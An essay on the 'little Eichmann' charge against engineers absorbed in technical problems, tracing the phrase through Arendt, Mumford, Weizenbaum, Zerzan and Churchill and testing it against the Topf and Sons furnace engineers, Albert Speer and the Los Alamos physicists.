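# Curiosity-Driven Engineers and the "Little Eichmann" Problem: How Interest in a Technical Problem Can Lead to Harmful Systems

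## The argument and where the phrase came from

"Little Eichmann" is a hostile label for a person whose ordinary, seemingly harmless work helps a destructive system run. The name comes from Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he struck the philosopher Hannah Arendt as an ordinary man who had never thought about what he was doing. Critics have since applied the label to bankers, bureaucrats and scientists. One version of the charge concerns engineers and scientists who work mainly because a problem interests them. Critics argue that such people can help build weapons, surveillance systems or dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) without asking what the work is for, and that they share the blame when harm follows.

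In an invented example, an engineer at a small company works on software that can follow one person from camera to camera through a crowded station, even when that person walks behind a pillar or takes off a coat. The problem is hard and rather lovely, and the engineer thinks about it in the shower. After eighteen months, the software loses one person in two hundred, down from one in five. All the test footage shows paid volunteers in a shopping centre. The company licenses the software to a firm that installs cameras, that firm sells a finished product to an interior ministry, and the ministry uses it to follow people home from demonstrations. The engineer would have refused if asked at the start to help find out where protesters live, but nobody asked, and the engineer never raised the subject.

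### Five steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. For some technical workers, the main motive is the problem itself.
2. That motive directs their attention to how a thing works and away from its use.
3. Divided work hides the use further, because each worker sees only a part of the system.
4. So these workers build things that they would not have chosen to build if they had considered the use.
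5. So they are partly to blame for the harm.

Psychologists call the motive in step 1 intrinsic motivation, which means doing work because it is interesting or satisfying in itself, not for pay, status or its results. It is not sinister, and crossword solvers and most good mathematicians have it. It also comes mixed with other motives, since the engineer in the example draws a salary and presumably likes having published a paper. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, called the kind of idea that sets it off "technically sweet".

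In step 2, the engineer loses sight of who will use the work, for what, and with what effect on others. These questions are hardest to answer for dual-use technology, which can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both helpful and harmful ones. The tracking software would find a lost child in the station as easily as it finds a protester. This gives the engineer an honest and comforting answer whenever the subject comes up, and the work itself contains few clues about the buyer. A chemist who makes nerve gas, by contrast, can hardly overlook its purpose. The argument is therefore most plausible for general-purpose tools, where a worker can stay absorbed for years without meeting anything that looks like a weapon.

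Steps 1 to 4 explain how decent people might come to make harmful things, and evidence can count for or against each of them. Step 5 is an accusation, which psychology and history can't establish on their own. It also needs a moral premise that the list leaves out, roughly that people have a duty to find out what their work is for, and that others may fairly blame them when they don't.

The explanation and the blame can each hold without the other. If the explanation is true of the tracking engineer, the blame might still be undeserved, because the software passed through two companies before it reached the ministry, and an engineer who had asked in the first month might have received a truthful answer about shopping centres. If the engineer instead knew about the ministry all along, found the work dull and stayed for the money, the explanation is false because curiosity played no part, but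 the engineer is, if anything, more to blame.

Critics who make this argument blame workers for a use that absorption in the problem and divided work hide from them. The more thoroughly the use is hidden, the less the workers could have known, and ignorance is normally an excuse. A critic who still blames them has to maintain that the ignorance was itself a choice, or at least a kind of carelessness. People who have used the phrase "little Eichmann" have dealt with this difficulty in very different ways, and some have not dealt with it at all.

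### From one Eichmann to many

The phrase was in circulation by the 1960s. The journalist John Dornberg used it in *Schizophrenic Germany*, published in the year of Eichmann's trial. In Anne Sexton's mid-1960s poem "Live", the speaker has spared a litter of puppies and is surprised to find that she is "Not an Eichmann". By then, the name could clearly refer to a type of person.

In a 1963 essay on conscience as disobedience, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm explicitly extended the comparison to everyone. He called Eichmann a symbol of the "organization man", the bureaucrat who sees men, women and children as numbers, and also "a symbol of all of us". He thought that we would do the same in Eichmann's place, and that in fact we do. For Fromm, the fault was obedience, because the organization man has lost the capacity to disobey. The Los Angeles Times article *The banality of the 'banality of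 evil'* recounts how this picture suited the Cold War by letting Western conservatives treat the Third Reich and the Soviet Union as the same sort of system, with Eichmanns in both. The article also argues that the picture was false of the Third Reich to begin with.

The American historian and critic of technology Lewis Mumford extended Eichmann's name to people in universities and laboratories as well as in government offices. In *The Pentagon of Power*, the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) described what he called the megamachine, a vast organisation that uses human beings as its parts. The labour armies that built the pyramids were the first megamachines, and the nuclear establishments of the United States and the Soviet Union were the latest. He used the plural "Eichmanns" for orderly people who would placidly carry out whatever such an organisation required.

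Two parts of Mumford's account bear on the five steps. He argued that the modern megamachine has partly replaced coercion with "rewards, or seeming rewards", so its servants do not feel like servants, and that it distances them from the killing. Aztec priests cut open their victims by hand, one at a time, and had to threaten onlookers who looked away in disgust. The planners of nuclear war sit underground beside a button and can contemplate a hundred million deaths "with less aversion than the killing of a few hundred bedbugs". This distance is a version of step 3. The rewards are a competing explanation to step 1, because people won over by rewards are not working for love of the problem. The historian of technology Zachary Loeb has a similar reading of Mumford. His *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* describes the scientists in the book as a "new priesthood" who gave up their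 freedom and responsibility, and the public as bribed more than entranced.

Another idea in *AI and the Myth of the Machine* helps with step 2. McGlynn (2026) compares the belief that technology inherently improves human life to theodicy, the branch of theology that tries to explain evil without blaming God. People who hold this belief credit a technology with its benefits but treat its harms as accidents or blame them on people who misused it. An engineer who thinks this way can sincerely consider how a technology will be used and still be reassured every time, which is a different failing from never considering it.

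Mumford's argument is weak evidence about why any actual scientist did anything. He argued by analogy, with pharaohs and sun gods, and many reviewers at the time complained about his pessimism. But he was describing what he thought was wrong with a civilisation, and he did not propose that anybody harm the people he called Eichmanns. The two best-known later uses of the phrase differ from his.

### The phrase and violence

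The American anarchist John Zerzan holds that civilisation and its technology are themselves the source of domination. His essay "Whose Unabomber?" (1995) concerned the man who had been posting and planting bombs since 1978, whom the FBI identified in 1996 as the former mathematician Theodore Kaczynski. The bombs killed three people and injured 23, and several of the targets were scientists or worked with computers. Zerzan asked when anyone apart from this bomber had ever called to account the "little Eichmanns" who were preparing a Brave New World. He objected to mail bombs because they could kill children and mail carriers, but he did not extend the same concern to the engineers.

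Others in the same anti-technology circles disagreed. Fifth Estate's *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* found some insight in the bomber's manifesto, along with "ponderous scholasticism and delusion", and called a person who spends almost two decades sending carefully made bombs "one variety of maniac".

Ward Churchill, a professor of ethnic studies at the University of Colorado, went further than Zerzan. His essay *Some People Push Back*, dated September 12, 2001, presented the previous day's attacks on the World Trade Center and the Pentagon as a response in kind to American bombing and sanctions in Iraq. Churchill wrote that the people who worked in the towers were civilians "of a sort" but not innocent, because they formed a "technocratic corps" at the heart of a financial empire that the American military served. He then asked whether there was any better way of penalising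 "the little Eichmanns inhabiting the sterile sanctuary of the twin towers".

Churchill saw the problem about ignorance and gave two conflicting answers to it. He first wrote that these people took part "both willingly and knowingly". If so, they were not thoughtless, and the comparison with Arendt's Eichmann becomes an ordinary charge of knowing wrongdoing. A few lines later he allowed that some of them might have been unaware of the consequences, but only because of their "absolute refusal to see", and he pointed out that "ignorance" derives from "ignore". The second answer is more interesting because it is the premise that step 5 needs. But he offered no evidence that this was true of anyone in the buildings, and he did not explain why a refusal to see would deserve death.

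Hardly anyone noticed the essay for about four years. Then in 2005 staff at Hamilton College in New York learned of it, and months of continuous media coverage followed, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Report on the Termination of Ward Churchill*. Churchill (2005), in *Churchill Replies*, complained of "gross distortions" and insisted that he had meant only the technicians of empire, not the janitors, firefighters and passers-by who died with them. The governor of Colorado still called for his dismissal on February 1. The next day the state's House of Representatives condemned the essay as an "evil and inflammatory blow against America's healing process", according to The Progressive's *In Defense of Ward Churchill*, which defended his right to publish it. A university inquiry found that the essay was protected speech but went on to examine his scholarship.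 The university dismissed him in 2007 for plagiarism and for fabricating and falsifying evidence in his work on Native American history.

Zerzan and Churchill both used the phrase while discussing violence against the people they were labelling, and both treated that violence as a kind of justice. Israel hanged Eichmann, so giving a programmer his name today suggests a punishment as well as a fault, regardless of how serious the fault is. A programmer who hears it has good reason to take it as a threat and little reason to keep listening to the explanation in steps 1 to 4, even though that explanation might be true. The political scientist Clemens Heni raised a different objection in 2008, writing that the phrase "belittles the Holocaust" because it spreads the guilt of a man who organised a genocide over a large share of modern office workers.

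The phrase also has milder uses, as when the philosopher Jason (2016) titled a review of a book on mass murder *Are We All Little Eichmanns?* For the absorbed engineer, a closer Nazi comparison is Albert Speer, the architect whom Hitler made minister of armaments. Speer had large creative ambitions and loved the work, whereas the Eichmann of the popular phrase merely did as he was told. A writer in The New Atlantis has asked engineers and technicians how different they really are from Speer.

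### The compulsive programmer

Fromm wrote about obedience, Mumford about rewards and distance, and Churchill about a comfortable elite that ignored the harm it helped cause, but none of them said much about curiosity. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early version of the argument that starts from love of the technical work. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. He published the argument first as an essay, *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1975), and then as a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

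Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, described young men in computer centres who worked twenty or thirty hours at a stretch, slept on cots beside the machine and talked only about their programs. He distinguished them from programmers who merely work hard. The ordinary professional treats programming as a means to an end, plans before sitting down at the console, discusses the problem with colleagues, and can describe the program sensibly in writing afterwards. The compulsive programmer uses the problem mainly as an excuse to interact with the computer. He is usually a superb technician, but he documents almost nothing. He takes on enormous projects with vague goals, such as a general system that can learn any board game or one that helps experts write still larger systems.

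Weizenbaum observed that these projects tend to stop when the programmer would have to break off and learn something from outside the computer, which is very close to step 2. The programmer is so absorbed that the rest of the world is only an interruption. He called the resulting skill "aimless, even disembodied", and compared the programmer to a monastic copyist who has beautiful handwriting but cannot read.

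The portrait is vivid, but it is one observer's account, unsupported by counts or interviews. An important difference from the curious engineer is that the compulsive programmer wants mastery. "The computer challenges his power, not his knowledge", Weizenbaum wrote, and the thrill of finding a deep error comes from proving his control over the machine. Someone who wants to understand things might at least become curious about what happens to the product, whereas someone who wants control over a small artificial world has no reason to look beyond it. Both motives are intrinsic, but they may well carry different risks.

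If the ordinary professional is as sensible as the chapter suggests, step 1 applies only to a few eccentrics. The 1975 essay applies it much more widely. It sees "no discontinuity" between the motives of the compulsive programmer and those of modern scientists and technologists in general, and describes the programmer as just the proverbial mad scientist with a computer for a theatre. The description of the computer room does little to support this broader claim. A passage reproduced by Edge, a website for essays on science, shows the worry behind it, which is that abstract systems, the games that computer people invent free of real-world constraints, "may fail catastrophically when their rules are applied in earnest".

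Most of the harm in the chapter is small. The programmer wrecks weeks of his own work, or leaves a computer centre dependent on code that only he understands. The book's example of harm on the scale that the "little Eichmann" argument is about comes from the Vietnam War. According to the University of St Andrews' lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel that a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. These scientists do not fit step 2 as it stands, because they had looked at the use and disliked it. They responded by turning it into another technical problem.

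## Eichmann and the engineers of Topf and Sons

Many of the historians who have studied Eichmann most closely believe he was not the ordinary, unthinking official that the label "little Eichmann" assumes. If they are right, he is the wrong example for critics of engineers to use. Other people fit the description better, and a few of them were engineers.

Eichmann was a travelling oil salesman when he joined the Nazi Party in April 1932. Seven months later he joined the SS, the party's paramilitary elite, and in 1934 he moved to its intelligence service, where he became known as a specialist on Jewish affairs. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, he went to Vienna to organise the forced emigration of Jews. The SS paid for this partly with money it had seized from other Jews. In October 1939 he had 4,700 people taken by train to Nisko, in occupied Poland, where the SS left them in an open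 meadow with no water and little food. He had added Vienna's Jews to the plan on his own initiative. He prepared the minutes of the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, at which senior officials coordinated the genocide, and his office then organised the deportations. In Hungary in 1944 he oversaw the deportation of 437,000 people by July. Most of them went to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered about three quarters on arrival.

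### What Arendt claimed

Arendt reported on the trial for The New Yorker and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. Eichmann struck her as almost a clown, and she wrote that he was "incapable of uttering a single sentence that was not a cliché". He boasted even when it damaged his defence. During his police interrogation, he repeatedly explained to the German Jewish officer questioning him why it was not his fault that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel.

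Arendt thought Eichmann could not see anything from another person's standpoint. She called this thoughtlessness and insisted that it was "by no means identical with stupidity". Public Seminar (2015) points out that the phrase "banality of evil" referred only to this thoughtlessness, and that Arendt used it just once in the body of the book and once in the postscript. She meant that she could find no motive in Eichmann on the scale of what he had done, only an eagerness to advance his career. She did not mean that the murder of millions was banal.

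Arendt rejected Eichmann's defence that he had followed orders, though many readers took her to be saying that he had merely done so. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in the year of the trial, encouraged that reading. Eichmann told the court that he had tried to live by Immanuel Kant's moral law. Arendt replied that he had put Hitler in the place of Kant's reasoning individual and tried to act as Hitler would have wished, which requires much more than obedience. She noted that when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, tried to stop the deportations late in the war, Eichmann resisted because he thought the order went against Hitler's will. She also supported the death sentence. Even under terror, she wrote, "most people will comply but some people will not", and she held Eichmann to that standard.

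### The evidence against her portrait

Arendt based her picture of Eichmann largely on how he chose to present himself while on trial for his life. In *Becoming Eichmann* (2006), the historian David Cesarani calculated that she watched at most four days of his testimony and relied on transcripts and recordings for the rest. He thought she had missed the sessions in which Eichmann was most forceful.

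Eichmann spoke much less guardedly in conversations that Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS, recorded in Buenos Aires in 1957. Arendt knew little of them beyond the excerpts printed in Life magazine. The philosopher Bettina Stangneth pieced together the surviving transcripts, tapes and notes for *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, published in German in 2011. Eichmann told fellow Nazis that he had not simply taken orders, which only an imbecile would have done, but had thought them through as an idealist. He also said that he would have been satisfied if the regime had killed all 10.3 million Jews it had counted. Stangneth concluded that Eichmann was playing a role when he presented himself as a dull clerk in Jerusalem, but she doesn't treat Arendt as a fool for believing him. The American Interest (2014) quotes her praise for Arendt's "courage to form a clear judgment",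 even at the risk of knowing too little.

What Eichmann said in the Sassen conversations agrees with what he did in Nisko, Vienna and Hungary, when he wasn't talking to a journalist. He had an audience of old comrades to impress, so these conversations, too, could be discounted as bragging, but he still chose what to brag about. Arendt had already put one such remark down to bragging. A former subordinate testified at Nuremberg that Eichmann had said he would "leap laughing into the grave" because the five million people on his conscience were a source of satisfaction.

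Deborah Lipstadt also reached a similar conclusion, using the memoir Eichmann wrote in his Israeli prison. She found that he understood Nazi racial doctrine and endorsed it. Cesarani and Christopher Browning, a historian of the Holocaust's rank-and-file killers, likewise judged him a committed antisemite who used his initiative. Some of Arendt's defenders reply that she never denied his antisemitism, only that he was a case of "insane hatred of Jews", and that in places she was summarising his own account of himself. That may well clear her of a crude mistake, but it does little to justify using his name for an engineer who bears no ill will to anybody.

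### The concept without the man

Browning probably offered the best defense of Arendt's idea. He thought she had found an important concept but picked the wrong example. In his view, Eichmann fooled her partly because the Third Reich contained so many people of the kind he was pretending to be.

Formosa, in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, also notes that Arendt had described thoughtlessness before the trial, in *The Human Condition* (1958), as a mass phenomenon and a trait of modern "jobholders" in general. Because Arendt did not derive the concept from Eichmann, it could still hold even if she was wrong about him.

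*Arendt, Thoughtlessness, and the Question of Little Eichmanns*, by the philosopher Larry Busk (2015), is the fullest attempt to apply Arendt's concept to Churchill's phrase. Busk argued that Churchill's remark about the World Trade Center is no longer "a simple defamation" when read alongside Arendt. He drew on her unfinished last work, *The Life of the Mind*, where thinking means examining the values and rules that one's society supplies, as Socrates did, without any promise of an answer. People who never do this are "like sleepwalkers", though they may be extraordinarily intelligent. Arendt had complained earlier that the "scientifically minded" officials who dealt in weapons of mass destruction "do not think".

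Busk then concluded that if telling right from wrong depends on thinking, we may demand that every sane person think, and people who live thoughtlessly are culpable for that alone, "even if they are not wearing the S.S. uniform". This is close to the premise needed for step 5 of the argument, and Busk reached it without wishing harm on anyone.

He did, however, cite Arendt's Eichmann as evidence that not everyone in the Third Reich was a zealot. His definition of thoughtlessness may also be too broad for the use critics of engineers want to make of it. He called people thoughtless if they cling to a set of norms without reflecting on them. That covers an engineer who believes that technology is always progress, but it also covers a convinced Nazi who recites doctrine, and very possibly the Eichmann of the Sassen conversations, who had thought a great deal about how to destroy the Jews but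 never considered their perspective. If the engineer and the convinced Nazi both count as thoughtless, thoughtlessness no longer explains how people without hatred come to do harm.

If Eichmann was a thoughtless cog with no intentions of his own, it is hard to say what people are blaming when they blame him. *Thoughtlessness and resentment* (2014) looks for an answer in Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of bad faith, a kind of self-deception in which people hide their own freedom from themselves. Bad faith gives critics something to blame, but critics must show it case by case, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a person deceived himself or simply did not know.

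The newer picture of Eichmann also strengthens Clemens Heni's objection, made in an article about what he called "soft-core" denial, that the phrase "little Eichmann" belittles the Holocaust. When people thought Eichmann was a dull clerk, users of the phrase could answer that they were comparing states of mind, not crimes. That answer is weaker now that Eichmann apparently did not think that way. A critic who considers an engineer thoughtless can make the same criticism without the insult by using Arendt's word, "thoughtless," and not naming Eichmann.

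### The furnace makers of Erfurt

The engineers of J. A. Topf and Sons were much closer to the type Eichmann pretended to be. The firm, in Erfurt, Germany, made malting equipment for breweries, chimneys, grain stores and, from 1914, furnaces for municipal crematoria. German law allowed only one body in a chamber at a time, required crematoria to keep each person's ashes separate, and forbade attempts to speed up the burning. Kurt Prüfer, the firm's crematorium engineer, had himself defended such standards. He insisted that cremation must not "sink to the same level as carcass incineration", according to *A Perfectly Normal Company*, an account by Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne, the museum on the old factory site.

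In 1939 the SS wanted a quick and cheap way to burn the bodies of the growing number of prisoners dying at Buchenwald. The Topf brothers, who ran the firm, could see the camp from their office windows, according to DW's *The German company that enabled the Holocaust* (2020). In May, Prüfer presented a mobile, oil-fired oven. He followed it with ovens with two incineration chambers, or muffles, then three, and then eight for Auschwitz-Birkenau. The SS illegally burned several bodies together in these ovens and mixed the ashes. Karen Bartlett, who wrote a book about the firm, observed in Time that Prüfer still called the 1939 design a "cremation oven" but labelled the chamber on the drawing "incineration chamber" instead of "cremation chamber".

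Topf also supplied the gas chambers' ventilation, which Prüfer's colleague Karl Schultze designed. Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company* recounts how Prüfer then suggested improving the killing process by heating the gas chamber with waste heat from the ovens, because the poison gas Zyklon B needs a temperature of about 26 °C to take effect. He also expected this to cool the fans on the ovens and make them perform better. The SS adopted the idea at once, but the fans kept overheating and workers eventually had to remove them.

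Dividing the work among departments did not hide any of this. The order passed through accounts, production and shipping, as any large order would, and so did knowledge of its purpose. A note of a telephone conversation that used the word "gas cellar" went to one of the owners, the works director, the commercial representative and the head of purchasing. Heinrich Messing, a fitter who installed ventilation in Birkenau in March 1943, wrote "undressing room" in his work report where the SS would have written "morgue". The Nazis had imprisoned Messing, a communist, in 1933. He worked thirty-five hours of overtime on the job in one week.

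### Sander's furnace

Fritz Sander, Prüfer's superior, was 66 and old enough to have retired. In the summer of 1942, as the SS was turning Birkenau into a centre for the murder of Europe's Jews, he decided that the existing ovens were too slow and, without any order from the SS, designed a four-storey furnace that worked like a large refuse incinerator. Workers would load bodies at the top on a kind of conveyor belt. The bodies would slide down a zigzag of sloping grates and catch fire from those burning below, and the ash would collect at the bottom. After two days of preheating, the furnace would need no fuel other than the bodies.

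On September 14, 1942, Sander explained the design to the Topf brothers in a letter that Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS* reproduces in part. Most of it reads like an ordinary design memo. He described the present system's faults and the "ideal solution", warned that rival firms were probably working on the same thing, and urged the brothers to apply for a patent quickly. Among these points, he wrote that he was quite aware that such an oven was "purely" a facility for extermination, so reverence, the separation of ashes and "emotions of any kind" had to be dispensed with. He thought the war made this indispensable.

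The firm applied for the patent a few weeks later. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons* dates the application to October 26 and credits it to Prüfer, but Sander's letter leaves little doubt that the design was Sander's. Prüfer said that it would not work and drew up an alternative. The patent office never granted the patent, and nobody built the furnace. In November 1945, the company still listed the application among its assets.

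Sander's letter is a serious problem for step 2, in which absorption in how a thing works draws attention away from its use, because he explicitly described the use. He treated the purpose as part of the specification, like the fuel supply, and the moral objection as another obstacle to design around. The Vietnam War scientists Weizenbaum described did something similar with their landmines, though they at least hoped to reduce the killing.

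### What the engineers said afterwards

The Soviet army arrested Prüfer, Sander, Schultze and the works director, Gustav Braun, in March 1946. According to The Holocaust Chronicle's *The Technology of Death*, Western scholars could not read the interrogations until 1993, when the historian Gerald Fleming found the file. The men were speaking in custody to an enemy who might execute them, so their statements deserve less trust than their wartime letters.

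The interrogator told Sander that he had started work on a better furnace on his own initiative despite knowing that innocent people were being killed. Sander answered that, as a German engineer, he saw it as his duty to use his specialist knowledge to help Germany win the war. He compared himself to an aircraft engineer, whose planes also destroy human beings. But Topf's furnaces did nothing to win the war, and the people in them were not soldiers. Sander died of a heart condition within weeks.

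Prüfer admitted to five visits to Auschwitz, but the museum counts at least a dozen. He said he had learned of the gassings in 1943, but he had known since the spring of 1942. Despite its title, Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials* reproduces the Soviet transcripts, in which he described seeing about sixty corpses of men and women one morning in Birkenau. He said he watched six of them being burned "and came to the conclusion that the furnaces were working well". Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Preservation of Evidence* records that an interrogator in Moscow asked him in 1948 whether he had known, while he was building the ovens, that they were for exterminating innocent people. He answered, "Yes, I knew that". The Soviet authorities sentenced him to twenty-five years, and he died in prison in 1952.

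### Why they did it

Prüfer told his interrogators that he had a contract, that his work mattered to the National Socialist state, and that the Gestapo, the secret police, would have killed him if he had refused. Fear is the weakest of these explanations. Facing History's *The Technology of Mass Murder* notes that there is no evidence that any German was executed for refusing to take part in the murder of Jews. According to Schüle's *Industrie und Holocaust* (2018), a pacifist at the firm named Georg Reinl refused to work on aircraft parts, and the management accepted his decision "without further ado". Schüle, the museum's curator, knows of nobody who refused to work for the SS.

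Money from the SS mattered little to the firm, but it mattered a good deal to Prüfer. The SS accounted for about two per cent of Topf's turnover but forty per cent of its oven sales, and ovens were Prüfer's whole department. The firm had nearly dismissed him in 1933 and 1934, and Jean-Claude Pressac, in a 1989 history that PHDN's *Auschwitz* reproduces, thought he never forgot it. He earned a commission on what he sold. In February 1941 he tried to resign because his salary had fallen from 630 to 360 Reichsmarks a month. He also mentioned his pride and his sick wife in his resignation letter. The brothers refused to release him and offered to discuss a raise. He was the only engineer in the firm who could do the work, so letting him go would have given them an easy way out of the SS business.

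The engineers' ideology is harder to judge. Prüfer and the Topf brothers joined the Nazi Party in April 1933, when joining was good for business. Rüdiger Bender, who chairs the society that supports the memorial, told DW that the leading engineers were not staunch Nazis. The brothers also employed communists and protected several people whom the regime persecuted as half-Jewish. None of this proves that the engineers were free of the prejudices around them. Even if they were lukewarm about the party, antisemitism could have made them more willing to help burn Jews than to help burn other people.

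In December 1941 Kurt Prüfer asked the Topf brothers for a bonus because he had worked out the three- and eight-muffle ovens mostly at home, in his free time. He called the designs pathbreaking "for later times" as well. Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Kurt Prüfer*, a set of worksheets for the museum's seminars on work and responsibility, includes the letter and a note that the firm paid him 150 Reichsmarks on Christmas Eve. On another occasion he reported that his ovens performed a third better than he had planned, and asked for his money. Judging by these letters, Prüfer was presumably both an engineer who liked his work and an underpaid man who wanted his due.

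In *When business helped a genocide*, Bender attributes Sander's furnace to his rivalry with Prüfer. The two men disliked each other, and each was determined to show that he was the better engineer. The museum agrees that Prüfer's success with the SS provoked Sander. On this reading, Sander was seeking status, which is not intrinsic motivation, even though nobody had asked him for a furnace. Van Baar and Huisman (2012), in *The Ovenbuilders of the Holocaust*, likewise list competition between parts of the firm among the causes, along with the urge to survive, the company's culture and the way people normalise wrongdoing and explain it away. They add that the Nazi regime supplied much of the motive and opportunity and removed the controls.

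The Topf engineers are good evidence that people without obvious fanaticism will improve a machine for disposing of murder victims without being asked, but poor evidence that curiosity makes them do it. Curiosity may still have played a part, since people use business letters to write about pay and performance, and an engineer fascinated by combustion might not have mentioned it there. The record does show that Prüfer's professional standards changed with the customer, from a concern for dignity when he sold ovens to towns to a concern for throughput when he sold them to the SS.

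### Speer, the supposed technician

Albert Speer gave the best-known version of Sander's defence. As Hitler's minister of armaments from 1942, he ran much of the German war economy. At the Nuremberg trial he accepted a general responsibility as a member of the government, but denied knowing that the regime was exterminating the Jews. He was sentenced to twenty years in prison. In his memoirs, published in German in 1969, he presented himself as an unpolitical architect absorbed in his tasks. He also wrote that technicians were often blindly devoted to their work because technology seemed morally neutral to them, and that he had exploited this devotion. His account closely matches steps 1 and 2, which he claimed to have seen happen on a vast scale.

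Historians have good reasons to doubt Speer's account. Before the war, when he was in charge of rebuilding Berlin, his office began evicting Jewish tenants to make room for his plans. Many were later deported. In September 1942, the month of Sander's letter, he approved building work to enlarge Auschwitz. His ministry depended on forced labourers and concentration camp prisoners, and in December 1943 he visited the tunnels of the Dora camp, where large numbers of prisoners were dying as they built rockets. In 1982 the historian Matthias Schmidt showed that Speer and his friend Rudolf Wolters had covered up the removal of incriminating passages, including ones about the evictions, from the official chronicle of Speer's office.

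Speer would have had no need to hide the record of the evictions if he had been too absorbed to notice them. He always denied hearing Himmler tell a meeting of Nazi leaders in Posen, in October 1943, that the Jews were being killed. But in a private letter of 1971, made public in 2007, he wrote that he had been there.

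## Los Alamos and the attraction of the problem

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs talked for decades about enjoying the work, some of them with embarrassment. This makes them much better witnesses to what curiosity does than the Topf engineers, who wrote to their employers about pay and performance and almost never about enjoyment. The physicists worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb during the Second World War. Its scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and from 1943 Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

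Unlike the engineer with the tracking software, the Los Alamos physicists knew from the start that they were making a weapon. Many of them joined because Germany might build an atomic bomb first, then kept working without much thought when that reason disappeared.

### How the reason lapsed

The physicist Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when a colleague, Robert Wilson, told him about a secret plan to separate uranium for a bomb. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, Feynman recalled that he refused and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began to pace the floor. He thought an atomic bomb was obviously possible, and he was frightened that Hitler might get one first. By four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was working out the limits of an ion beam.

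At Los Alamos, Feynman argued with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, and told him he was crazy. Feynman explained that he forgot whom he was talking to: "when I hear about physics, I just think about physics." They also raced each other at mental arithmetic, and after several years of practice Feynman won perhaps one race in four.

This kind of absorption could also slow work on the bomb. Stanley Frankel, who had worked out how to calculate the explosion on IBM punched-card machines, became so taken with the machines that he made one print a table of arctangents, even though the laboratory already had such tables. Meanwhile, the group he was supposed to be supervising slowed almost to a halt. Feynman called this the "computer disease", and it closely resembles what Weizenbaum saw in his computer centre thirty years later.

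When Feynman took over the group, its young Army recruits had finished three problems in nine months, punching numbers that nobody had explained to them. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what the numbers were for. They were thrilled to be fighting a war, began working nights and inventing better methods, and solved nine problems in the next three months. The group had also changed its supervisor and learned to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose explains only part of the improvement. Still, learning the use made the problem more interesting to these recruits, which counts against any simple version of step 2, in which interest in the problem and attention to its use compete.

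Germany had practically abandoned its own bomb project as early as 1942, according to *The Early Days of Pugwash*, but most people at Los Alamos could not have known that. This was becoming clear by the end of 1944, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. In testimony reprinted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), Oppenheimer said the pace of work then increased. He doubted that the laboratory had ever tried harder to speed up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb on Japan. He explained that people were "still more frantic to have the job done" so that the weapon would be available if needed.

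Feynman's explanation was less flattering. He told the BBC's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981) that he had acted "immorally", by which he meant failing to reconsider the work when Germany was defeated, not joining in the first place. He had forgotten why he joined, so reconsidering never occurred to him. In the earlier talk he had said that people start for a good reason, work very hard and take pleasure in the work, "and you stop thinking, you know; you just stop". After the test explosion in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, he sat on a jeep and beat drums while Wilson, who had recruited him, moped and said, "It's a terrible thing that we made."

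Feynman was a famous storyteller recalling events from thirty or more years earlier, and his details vary. The drumming follows the test in one version and Hiroshima in the other. But he had little to gain by accusing himself, and Bethe testified to something similar in 1954. Bethe was "unhappy to admit" that he had paid little attention to the moral questions during the war because there was a very hard job to do. He said he began thinking about them only when the bomb dropped on Japan, or perhaps a little before.

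### What Oppenheimer called sweet

Oppenheimer's famous phrase comes from the same hearing as Bethe's testimony, and he applied it to two different weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American nuclear programme after the war, suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after four weeks of closed hearings. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* notes that the government vacated the revocation in 2022.

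One of the charges against Oppenheimer was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed its development. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, with no obvious upper limit on its size. In October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists he chaired advised against an all-out effort to build one. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

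On April 13, 1954, Oppenheimer's own lawyer questioned him about the committee's 1949 advice. Oppenheimer said the committee would have written in a different tone if it had known then what it learned by early 1951. He explained this with a general rule: people who see something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it", and they start arguing about what to do with it only once it works. His example was the atomic bomb. He did not think anybody had opposed making it, though there were some debates about its use once it existed.

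Three days later, Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, asked whether Oppenheimer's worries about the hydrogen bomb had grown as it became more practical. Oppenheimer said this was "the opposite of true". He called the 1949 design "a tortured thing", and since it might not work, people could also argue that they didn't want it. The 1951 design, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The only remaining problem was the military, political and "humane" one of what to do with the weapon once they had it.

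In his remark about the atomic bomb, Oppenheimer applied a general rule to events nine years earlier and left out Hitler. Taken literally, the remark poorly explains why Los Alamos existed. His remark about the hydrogen bomb describes his own change of mind and is more troubling. He had told the hearing that the committee objected because "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". A better design should not have removed that objection, since an evil weapon is worse if it works.

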